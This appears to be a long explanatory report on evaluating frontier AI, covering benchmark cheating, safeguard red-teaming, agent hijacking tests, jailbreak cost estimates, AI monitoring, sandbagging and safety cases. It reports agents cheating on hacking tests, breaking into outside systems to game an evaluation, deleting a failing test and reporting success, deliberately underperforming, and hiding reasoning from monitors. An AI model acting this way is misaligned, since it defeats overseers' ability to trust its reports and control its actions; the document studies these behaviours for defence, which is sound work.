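| Leave out all 24 runs | 90/176 = 51% |

Leaving out the runs where the agent cheated gives it a higher score here than accepting the cheats. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, leaving out those runs also removes many of the hardest attempts.

Counting the ten as failures is the better default, and it matches CAISI's rule for its version of CVE-Bench. But a low score on a hacking test makes a model look safer, so this rule can work in a developer's favor. An agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. If it could have done so in all 24 runs, its score would be 57%. The evaluator should close the loophole and rerun those tasks or, if that isn't possible, report the range from 45% to 57%.

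The evaluator should also report the 24 attempts separately, including the 14 that failed, because they are evidence of how the agent might behave in real work. Some cheating also demonstrates the skill the test is meant to measure. In one misconfigured and impossible task, a model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own test systems. It got no flag, so it would score zero for that run.

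## Testing safeguards against misuse

Tests with the safeguards off show what the coding model can do, but most criminals will use the released version, which has them on. The company therefore also needs to red-team the safeguards and measure how hard they are to bypass. The Network's guide excludes such tests, but AISI has published a procedure for them.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak works for almost any harmful request, so once one person finds it, thousands of others can use it.

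### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, came with a template of questions for developers. The procedure has five steps, which the company might work through like this:

| Step | Questions for the developer | Possible answer for the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | What must the safeguards prevent, and who might attempt it? | Amateurs must not get help breaking into other people's networks |
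| Describe the safeguards | Which measures will the released system have? | Refusal training, filters, identity checks and daily fixes |
| Gather evidence | What shows that they work, and has an outsider gathered or checked it? | Six weeks of attacks by hired experts, plus public test sets |
| Plan for reassessment | How will the company notice if they weaken after release? | New attacks every month and rewards for reported jailbreaks |
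| Judge sufficiency | Do the evidence and the plan show that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on doing so? | A written justification that an outside evaluator reviews |

A rule for users can't be tested, so the first step is to turn it into a testable requirement for the safeguards. For example, a policy that forbids customers to launch cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop customers from using the model to launch them.

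For the second step, AISI distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. *System* safeguards limit what people with access to a model can get from it, *access* safeguards prevent some people from using it at all, and *maintenance* safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A company that lists only filters and identity checks has not explained how it will keep them effective after release, when thousands of people start probing them.

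Evidence can come from red-teaming, existing sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. Testers can attack the safeguards together or one at a time. Separate results are easier to interpret but hard to combine. If a filter and refusal training each stop 90% of attacks, together they stop 99% only if their failures are independent, and they may not be, because a well-disguised request may get past both.

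The last step is the weak point, because developers set the requirement themselves and also judge whether they have met it. AISI recommends showing the justification to outsiders and perhaps publishing a redacted version. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It calls for developers to report results for each major version they offer, since customers on different platforms may get the same model with different safeguards. It also calls for them to report how often safeguards block harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would pass any test of misuse.

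### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

If hired experts get round the safeguards in two days, managers still don't know whether the safeguards are good enough for release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI staff helped write, shows how an imaginary developer could answer that question.

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to serious harm. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected model. They may reword or split the requests and tackle them in any order. Each answer gets a mark from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's. Each red-teamer's result is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

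A lazy or unskilled red team makes safeguards look strong. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. They also want the red team to have at least the same resources as the attackers, who in this example are novices with less than $30,000.

The next step converts time into harm:

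added harm per year = *a* × *D* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. *P*₁ is the average chance of success with the protected model, and *P*₀ is the average chance with no model. Both depend on how long attackers persist. The developer works out *P*₁ from the chance of success with the unprotected model, allowing for the time it takes to get round the safeguards. If an attacker needs *t* days to reach a given chance of success without safeguards, and getting round them takes *E* days, reaching the same chance now takes *t* + *E* days.

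The figures in this example are invented. Each year 100 amateurs try to shut down a hospital network, and each success does $10 million of damage. With an unprotected coding model, an amateur would make one harmful request a day. The red team needs an extra day and a half to get each request past the safeguards. A separate test of account bans shows that an attacker loses an account after every four requests and needs two days to get another, which adds half a day per request. Each request therefore takes three days instead of one, so an attacker achieves as much in 90 days with the protected model as in 30 with the unprotected one.

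| Days before giving up | Attackers per year | Chance with no model | Chance with unprotected model | Chance with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 90 | 30 | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 180 | 10 | 4% | 40% | 12% |
| Expected successes | | 0.7 | 13 | 3.3 |

The protected model adds 2.6 successes, or $26 million of harm, a year, compared with $123 million for the unprotected one. If the company has set its limit at $40 million, it can release the protected model. But if the red team finds a quicker method that takes only one day per request, the three chances in the last column might rise to 2%, 8% and 20%, and the added harm to $49 million, which is over the limit.

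The estimate is just as sensitive to numbers that no red team can measure. If 200 amateurs try instead of 100, the added harm doubles to $52 million with no change in the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and much of the evidence in their safety case is expert judgement. They suggest using pessimistic assumptions but warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms. The method is probably more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether to release a model, because a wrong guess about the number of attackers affects both sets equally.

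(Anyone who works from the paper should know that its formula for harm with no model contains the unprotected model's curve, apparently a misprint.)

### How quickly the company must respond

In the example safety case, the red team keeps working after release. It searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model. The month is a placeholder for however long a real company would need.

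Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is short enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers still need time to do the rest of the work, so harm doesn't jump at once. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit.

The coding company has a smaller margin. If its estimate rose from $26 million by half a million dollars a day, it would reach the $40 million limit after 28 days. Taking a month to respond would be slightly too long, but a company that could respond within a week would have three weeks to spare.

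The imaginary developer also retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. An ordinary red-team exercise would understate the value of these updates, because a red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak in the morning could get through the whole list of requests by evening. The specialists assume that a real attacker could use only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests.

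This reasoning works only for slow attacks. An agent that can break into a small firm's network in two hours leaves no time for a fix, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. The hospital example depends on amateurs needing weeks even with the model's help. As hacking agents improve, that assumption will become harder to defend, and safeguards will have to stop the first successful jailbreak from doing serious damage.

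The safety case also assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, so its safeguards have to be part of the model. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect might not survive further training by users.

### AgentHarm and malicious users

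A company that doesn't have the resources for weeks of red-teaming can start with a public test set. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for agents, which AISI built with the security company Gray Swan AI. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint, for 440 in all.

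The test set runs in Inspect and uses 104 imitation tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The search tool returns invented websites, and the email is never delivered. The scorer checks whether the agent used every necessary tool, in the right order, and wrote to the right address. An autograder judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit.

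This *harm score* measures how well an agent carries out a harmful task as well as whether it refuses, because some jailbreaks make a model comply but also make it less competent, and so less dangerous. Each task also has a harmless version, which measures how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse.

The 2024 results for four models, all long since replaced, show the difference that a single known attack made:

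| Model | Harm score, no attack | Refusals, no attack | Harm score, attack | Refusals, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

The attack did not make Claude noticeably less capable. On the tasks it didn't refuse, Claude scored 81.9% under attack and 82% on the harmless versions.

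A run of AgentHarm's public test tasks with GPT-4o took about ten minutes and cost less than $5. The tasks are only in English, the user sends a single message, and the imitation tools make the tasks easier than real crimes. Andriushchenko and colleagues withheld 30% of the tasks to detect contamination. They run the withheld tasks on copies of models whose original developers can't see the questions.

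### Agent hijacking

In *agent hijacking*, the attacker is someone other than the user, who hides instructions in an email, file or website that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task for the user. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo to test for this, and CAISI extended it.

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data designed to make it do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes several days' work on AgentDojo. The staff fixed bugs, connected it to Inspect and added more damaging attacks, such as getting the agent to run an untrusted program, steal all of a user's cloud files or email tailored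 phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. Their version is public, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* includes their extensions.

CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against the model using some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system around the agent.

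Repeating attacks also raised their average success rate across five selected attack tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some of these attacks must keep failing however often a criminal repeats them. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email matters much less than one that deletes a user's files and demands a ransom.

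Some developers now publish scores on both test sets. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm without any jailbreak and a 33% success rate for attacks on the original AgentDojo. The model answered almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat, even under attack, so its training to refuse seems to have carried over poorly to work with tools. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reported much lower rates of 4–14% and 1–5%, depending on the model's mode. Grok 4.20 appears to have done much worse, though the test conditions may have changed. Neither card shows progress or decline since the 2024 results, because a violation rate isn't a harm score.

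### Why a fixed set of attacks goes out of date

A company that had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only against AgentDojo's existing attacks would have badly underestimated the danger of hijacking. Developers can train models to resist published attacks, so scores on a fixed set may improve while the danger stays the same, because criminals can look for new attacks.

CAISI says tests have to adapt to each model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one way to do this. Gray Swan invited the public to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. CAISI and AISI helped analyse the results.

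Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An evaluator who uses attacks developed on weaker models will therefore tend to overestimate how resistant the stronger ones are. The organisers plan to add new attacks every quarter.

Results are hard to compare over time when the test changes. If attackers succeed 10% of the time this year and 20% next year, the safeguards may have become worse or the attackers better. A sensible evaluator would keep the old attacks for comparison and report the results of fresh red-teaming separately, along with the hours spent on it.

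*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimates assume the attacker uses software that FAR.AI's staff built to combine known jailbreak components in many ways. In July, Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $58 to break across every subject tested and $24 for hacking alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The staff found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

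Cost is a better measure than a pass rate because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. The $14,000 figure still depends on one set of known components, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. In February AISI had already announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard. That is the right way to use any fixed set of attacks, because failing reveals a weakness but passing shows only that the model withstood those attacks.

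### Disclosure and bounties

Outsiders will find jailbreaks whether or not a company invites them to look. In ordinary software, *vulnerability disclosure* means reporting a flaw privately and giving the company time to fix it before publishing the details. A *bounty* programme pays for such reports. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far this approach can reduce the risks of generative AI.

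The software industry's approach to disclosing flaws fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A software company can often correct the faulty line of code, but a safeguard that blocks one jailbreak may miss a reworded version. Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier, because some attacks in the Gray Swan competition worked on several companies' models. A finder who waits for one company's fix before publishing could still expose the other companies' customers. A disclosure scheme for safeguards therefore needs a way to warn every affected developer.

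In the example safety case, jailbreaks reported through a bounty go into the next daily update, and reports of new ones are used to keep the estimate of risk current. Participants are paid only for requests they fulfil, which gives them a reason to keep trying, and a public programme attracts a wider range of people than a small team of contractors. However, the results can serve as a measurement only if participants also record how long each success took, which most people who report a flaw have no reason to do unless the programme requires it.

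The reward has to compete with what other buyers offer. If the coding company pays $5,000 for a universal jailbreak that a criminal would buy for $20,000, some finders will sell to the criminal. Three months without a report could then mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the company pays too little. The company can find out which by hiring a few experts to attack the same safeguards and paying them whether or not they succeed.

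## Monitoring AI systems and writing a safety case

Safeguards mostly protect against people who misuse a model. The company with the coding model also has to watch the agent itself, because its 200 engineers now use it on internal code, where the agent could do damage even if nobody misuses it.

A monitor can only catch behaviour that leaves some trace. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is now typically another AI model that reviews the agent's work, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

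### What a monitor can look at

Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to repair a payment program that fails one of its tests. The agent deletes the test and reports that all remaining tests pass.

| What the monitor examines | What it might find | Why it might miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A command that deletes the test | Programmers often delete outdated tests |
| Outputs | A report that all remaining tests pass | The report is true, though misleading |
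| Written reasoning | A remark that deleting the test is easier than fixing the fault | The agent may not write this down, or may write a plausible excuse |
| Internal activations | A pattern of internal numbers that usually accompanies cheating | The pattern may not appear with a new kind of cheating |

Monitoring only an AI system's actions works best when the harm is obvious, such as when the system sends the customer database to a stranger. Taylor, who led AISI's research on the subject, and colleagues call this a minimum for oversight that is not enough on its own. They consider the system's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, the most informative signal at present.

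OpenAI researchers reported supporting evidence in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when it could read the agent's reasoning. Giving the monitor more computing power also helped, and helped more when it could read the reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies improved the results further.

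But an agent can do harm without writing about it, as often happened in AISI's study of its July incident.

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally. To monitor them, researchers collect activations from runs they have labelled as honest or cheating, then fit a simple classifier called a *linear probe*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This takes far less computing than having a second model read the whole transcript. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internals, describes probes that detect *reward hacking* while the model is still working. Reward hacking means earning credit for a task without doing it properly. Some developers have begun to use simple probes in their products, but Taylor and colleagues judge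 the more advanced methods too immature for most safety-critical work.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds messages between agents to the list. If one agent plans a theft and another copies the files, a monitor that reads each transcript separately may see nothing wrong in either.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and do something seriously wrong in one of them. Over 100 days, there are 100 serious incidents among a million tasks. The company is considering three arrangements:

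| Arrangement | Incidents caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor: catches 95% of incidents, wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Strict monitor: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Sensitive monitor, with a second monitor that confirms 90% of its real alarms and 5% of its false ones | 86 | 500 | 15% |

The sensitive monitor misses five incidents, but 99 out of 100 of its alarms are false because harmless tasks vastly outnumber harmful ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company needs 17 hours of checking a day. The strict monitor cuts this to less than two hours but misses 30 incidents. Using both monitors together requires about an hour of human checking a day and misses 14 incidents.

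The third arrangement depends on the second monitor making different mistakes from the first. If both were copies of the same model, the same excuse would probably mislead both, and the second would confirm many more of the first one's false alarms than a different model would.

Alarms also become less believable as agents improve. If serious incidents fell to one every ten days, only about one in a thousand of the sensitive monitor's alarms would be real, and staff might start dismissing them without reading them.

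The monitor's best setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If the monitor blocks the agent, 100 false alarms a day would interrupt each engineer about every other day. If it only marks the task for later review, false alarms are less disruptive, but the review may come too late to stop the agent from, for example, deleting a database.

The company can count false alarms by checking the monitor's alerts, but it may never learn about harmful behaviour the monitor missed. Testers therefore plant harmful behaviour in staged settings, such as those in AISI's ControlArena, and count how often the monitor catches it. Even if the monitor catches 30 out of 30 planted attempts, its true catch rate could be as low as about 90%, and real attempts may be harder to spot. AISI also has a team that attacks the monitors frontier developers use internally.

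Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its agents adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### Why monitoring may weaken

*Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, examines whether these methods will keep working. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the research. They concluded that oversight relies on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act, and they describe more than twenty ways this could happen.

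Monitoring that relies on written reasoning is especially at risk. Some designs would let a model reason entirely in its internal state, leaving no text to read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, but written reasoning could become less useful to monitors even if they don't. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, since it could then plan a theft without leaving the monitor anything to read. The other is how well a model controls what it writes, since it could then leave the theft out of its written reasoning.

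OpenAI's researchers found that models get better at reasoning without text as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. Developers ordinarily do much of this to make models more capable. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. The researchers still expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

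Developers can also damage the signal by training on it. If they penalise a model whenever it writes about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that the signal is fragile, but does not rule out training on it. Rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer, and the Forum thinks future research could show that this benefit justifies some loss of monitorability.

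Other kinds of evidence have their own weaknesses:

- Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so a monitor that does well in staged settings may do worse in real use.
- Agents currently store memories as text. If they stored them as lists of numbers, or kept learning between sessions, an investigator might be unable to find out what an agent had known when it caused an incident.
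- Training may change how a model represents ideas internally, so a probe fitted to last year's model could stop working.
- As agents take on harder work, people will find it harder to tell whether an action is harmful.

These predictions rest largely on expert judgement. In the ratings, "likely" means a 55–75% chance of the problem reaching the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. Stronger evidence came in December, when *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on AISI's tests of unreleased models. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had already described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as more capable and better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's own findings are especially persuasive because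 a developer has little to gain from announcing that its models will be harder to monitor.

Taylor personally thinks that people who monitor today's models can usually catch them when they deliberately do bad things. It is harder to catch models that aren't aware of their own fault, such as one that misbehaves only when it meets a hidden trigger.

Developers can slow the decline by using more computing. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned briefly, but it used more computing in total. A developer could choose the smaller model for sensitive work, such as changing the company's security software.

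### Monitoring agents across a market

A government can't read every AI agent's transcripts the way a company can read those of its own agents. In spring 2026 AISI published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents, intended to find out what tasks agents perform and to provide a way to monitor them.

Counting tools is useful because an agent can affect other systems only through them. A tool that reads a calendar can do little harm, but one that transfers money could empty an account. If officials repeated the count every few months and found many more payment tools, they would know to look more closely at agents in finance, perhaps before anything went wrong.

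Officials would need figures on use as well as a count of tools, because a thousand payment tools with ten users each matter less than one with a million. Public listings also leave out tools that companies build for themselves. A tool's label can mislead too, since an agent with a command line can do almost anything, including make payments.

### From results to a safety case

A safety case connects test scores and monitoring records to the decision about whether a system is safe enough to use, which they don't settle on their own. It makes a *claim*, gives an *argument* for it and supports the argument with *evidence*.

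In November 2024 AISI published a template for one part of a safety case, which shows that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. This is an *inability* argument: the system can't cause the harm, so it is safe whatever its user wants. For an early version of the coding model, such an argument might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot break into a small firm's network without expert help |
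| Argument | A break-in requires finding a weakness, exploiting it and reaching the files. The tests of these steps are no harder than the real thing, so an agent that fails them would fail in a real attack |
| Evidence | No successes in 150 runs, with a large token budget, carefully tuned prompts and a check of the transcripts for broken tools |

Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer find its weak points. For example, the tests may leave out a route that real attackers use, such as tricking an employee, or the testers may have tuned the prompts badly.

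The evidence may also be weaker than it looks. If the 150 runs were independent, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 2%. But if the testers ran 15 tasks ten times each, with a within-task correlation of 0.5, the 150 runs would be equivalent to about 27 independent runs, and the true rate could be as high as 10%.

The agent might even have failed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it. Taylor lists AISI's most difficult sandbagging models among the cases much harder to catch.

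### When the model gains the capability

An inability argument fails once the agent can do what the claim rules out. If the next version of the coding model breaks into the practice network, the company can't restore the claim with more testing. This has already happened with some frontier models. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

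The company then needs new arguments, each covering fewer of the people who could cause harm. The argument that a model is unable to do the harm covers customers, careless engineers and thieves, because none of them has a model that can do it. Safeguards can support an argument about customers, as in the misuse safety case, and monitors can support one about the company's own agents. Neither helps if a thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere, so the company also has to show that its files are secure. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*: filters and refusals have measurable failure rates, and no control inside the model protects against theft.

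Even together, the company's two monitors miss 14 of 100 incidents, so the company also has to address missed incidents in its monitoring argument. It might argue that they would do limited harm because the agents can't reach customer data or change the live payment system.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims about monitoring that independent evaluators could check while working inside a developer. They include that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Coverage matters as much as accuracy. If the two monitors watched only half of the company's agents, they would catch about 43% of incidents, not 86%. Trust is a problem because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the agent's faults.

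A safety case can also go out of date without anyone noticing. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, but its researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to name the properties their arguments depend on, measure them regularly and forecast whether they will last. For the coding model, the company could repeat the planted attempts after every update and withdraw the monitoring argument if the share caught fell below an agreed level.

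### Safety cases for training runs

An agent can cause harm before release. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, as Goodfire recounts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

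Bu (卜) describes what the documents should cover in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. The training team has to explain how it reduces misbehaviour during training, for example by finding and repairing tasks that reward cheating. It also has to show that its sandboxes are secure and that monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, the run stops automatically. This rule addresses the risk of leaving a run unwatched over a weekend, but staff facing thousands of false alarms might acknowledge them without investigating.

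Another team member then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The chief scientist and senior leaders in research and safety review the result, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI would also tie responsibility for safety to performance reviews, let auditors check the evidence, and publish its own findings after serious incidents. It was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

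Two weeks later, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Its staff argue that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. They set out the technical practices and controls they consider most urgent. They want to develop these with companies, perhaps as a basis for later formal standards, but are not trying to make them mandatory.

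AISI and OpenAI agree that controls have to begin before release, and both expect their advice to develop further. They differ most clearly in their intended audience. OpenAI wrote rules for itself, which its managers can enforce, whereas AISI wants practices for the whole industry but can only persuade companies to adopt them.

The agreement doesn't show that either copied the other. AISI attributes its views to three years of testing and research with industry and with technical authorities such as CAISI, while OpenAI attributes its guidelines to what it has learned so far. Neither organisation names the other in these explanations, though AISI's industry partners include OpenAI.

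### What an internal audit would check

Everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI and may want the run to go ahead. An *internal audit* function would also work for the company, but it would report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which it could work in an AI company. At the company with the coding model, its auditors might ask:

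| Level | Questions for the auditors | How quickly the answers go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the hacking tests show the agent's real ability? Do the filters withstand new attacks? | Quickly, because models and jailbreaks change |
| Systems | Do the logs record every agent? Do alarms reach someone? Who can copy the model's files? | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can stop a release? Did the board see the dissenting report? Has anyone overruled a safety decision? | Slowest |

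Checks of the model provide the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Checks of systems and governance cost less and cover failures that no hacking test would reveal, such as an alarm that goes to an engineer who has left the company. Most outside testing still covers particular capabilities and safeguards, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether whole companies follow their safety rules. Companies could limit the extra cost by using their existing arrangements for outside model tests.

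Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three releases. The company could review its governance once a year but recheck the model and its monitors before each release.

Auditors who can read code, logs and test results produce better evidence but could also leak secrets. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. That seems sensible, although the executive still depends on the company for a salary. Publishing some results would help outsiders judge whether the auditors are doing their job.

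Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must choose an internal or outside team to check their management of the most serious risks and report the results to the board.

### What evaluators should publish

Canada's institute wrote the Network's guidance on reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which applies to both companies and outside evaluators. It recommends that evaluators be open by default and state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. An assurance firm paid by the coding company should therefore disclose the payment.

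The Canadian authors want almost every score reported with a confidence interval. In their example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A rival model that scores 87 might not be better, although the paired method might still find a real difference if both models answered the same questions.

They advise evaluators not to publish three kinds of material: dangerous information in test questions, attack methods that would help criminals, and test items that developers might use in training. Evaluators can still describe how they built and checked a private test, and perhaps invent harmless examples to show what its questions are like.

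How much to disclose also depends on the reader. A public report on the coding model might say that red-teamers got past its safeguards in two days and describe the kinds of request they tried. The company would get the actual jailbreaks so it could block them, and AISI or CAISI might receive them through a secure channel.

Evaluators haven't agreed how much of a test to keep private. Holding back a few questions can reveal contamination but does little to prevent it, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. According to the Canadian paper, only withholding a large share would greatly reduce the risk. An evaluator who withholds that much should let an independent reviewer examine the private questions in confidence.

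## Testing applications built on AI models

Most companies that use AI don't train their own models. A bank or an airline usually pays a developer for access to a model and builds a product, or *application*, around it. The application adds instructions, company documents, filters and links to other software, and any of these can fail even if the model works well.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which Singapore AISI wrote for the Network, shows how the same weakness takes different forms in a model and in the applications built on it. A model that makes things up might invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and one with more autonomy might process the wrong refund. General benchmarks don't contain the company's refund policy, so evaluators can learn little about this risk from a model's high place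 on a public leaderboard. They should test the application the way customers use it, with the same filters, memory and tools, but without connecting it to live systems.

### Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Singapore has designed its main safety tools for testing applications built on AI models. They come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. In 2022 the authorities introduced AI Verify, a toolkit for testing older kinds of AI against principles such as safety and fairness, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*. Project Moonshot, which is for testing applications built on language models, followed in 2024.

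Moonshot is free software that combines benchmarks with red-teaming and runs on the tester's own machines. One sample question from the AI Verify Foundation (2024) is whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken; the correct answer is no, because the dish is Malay. Testers can add questions about their own business and have Moonshot run them whenever programmers change the application. For red-teaming, testers can write the attacks themselves or have Moonshot's attack modules generate them. Moonshot can send the attacks to several applications at once (OECD, *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*).

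IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is the accompanying written guide, which is voluntary. It covers five risks: false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and attacks through prompts. Testers begin with *output testing*, which examines only the application's answers. If the answers are poor, *component testing* helps find the part responsible.

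Moonshot has ready-made tests for the Starter Kit, but AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists them for only four of the five risks. The missing risk is bias, for which IMDA recommends no standard benchmark because each use has its own definition of fairness. When IMDA published the guide in January 2026, it was still developing several of its recommended benchmarks, including those on Singapore's law and general facts.

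### A chatbot that might leak personal data

Suppose a broadband company builds a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions and can look up their names, phone numbers, addresses and payments. The company hires an outside auditor before launch.

The auditor first chooses which risks to test. Data leakage is an obvious one, but the auditor has to define what counts as a leak, because customers are allowed to see their own bills and not their neighbours'. The *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that steer the chatbot, may also be sensitive, especially if a programmer has put a database password in it.

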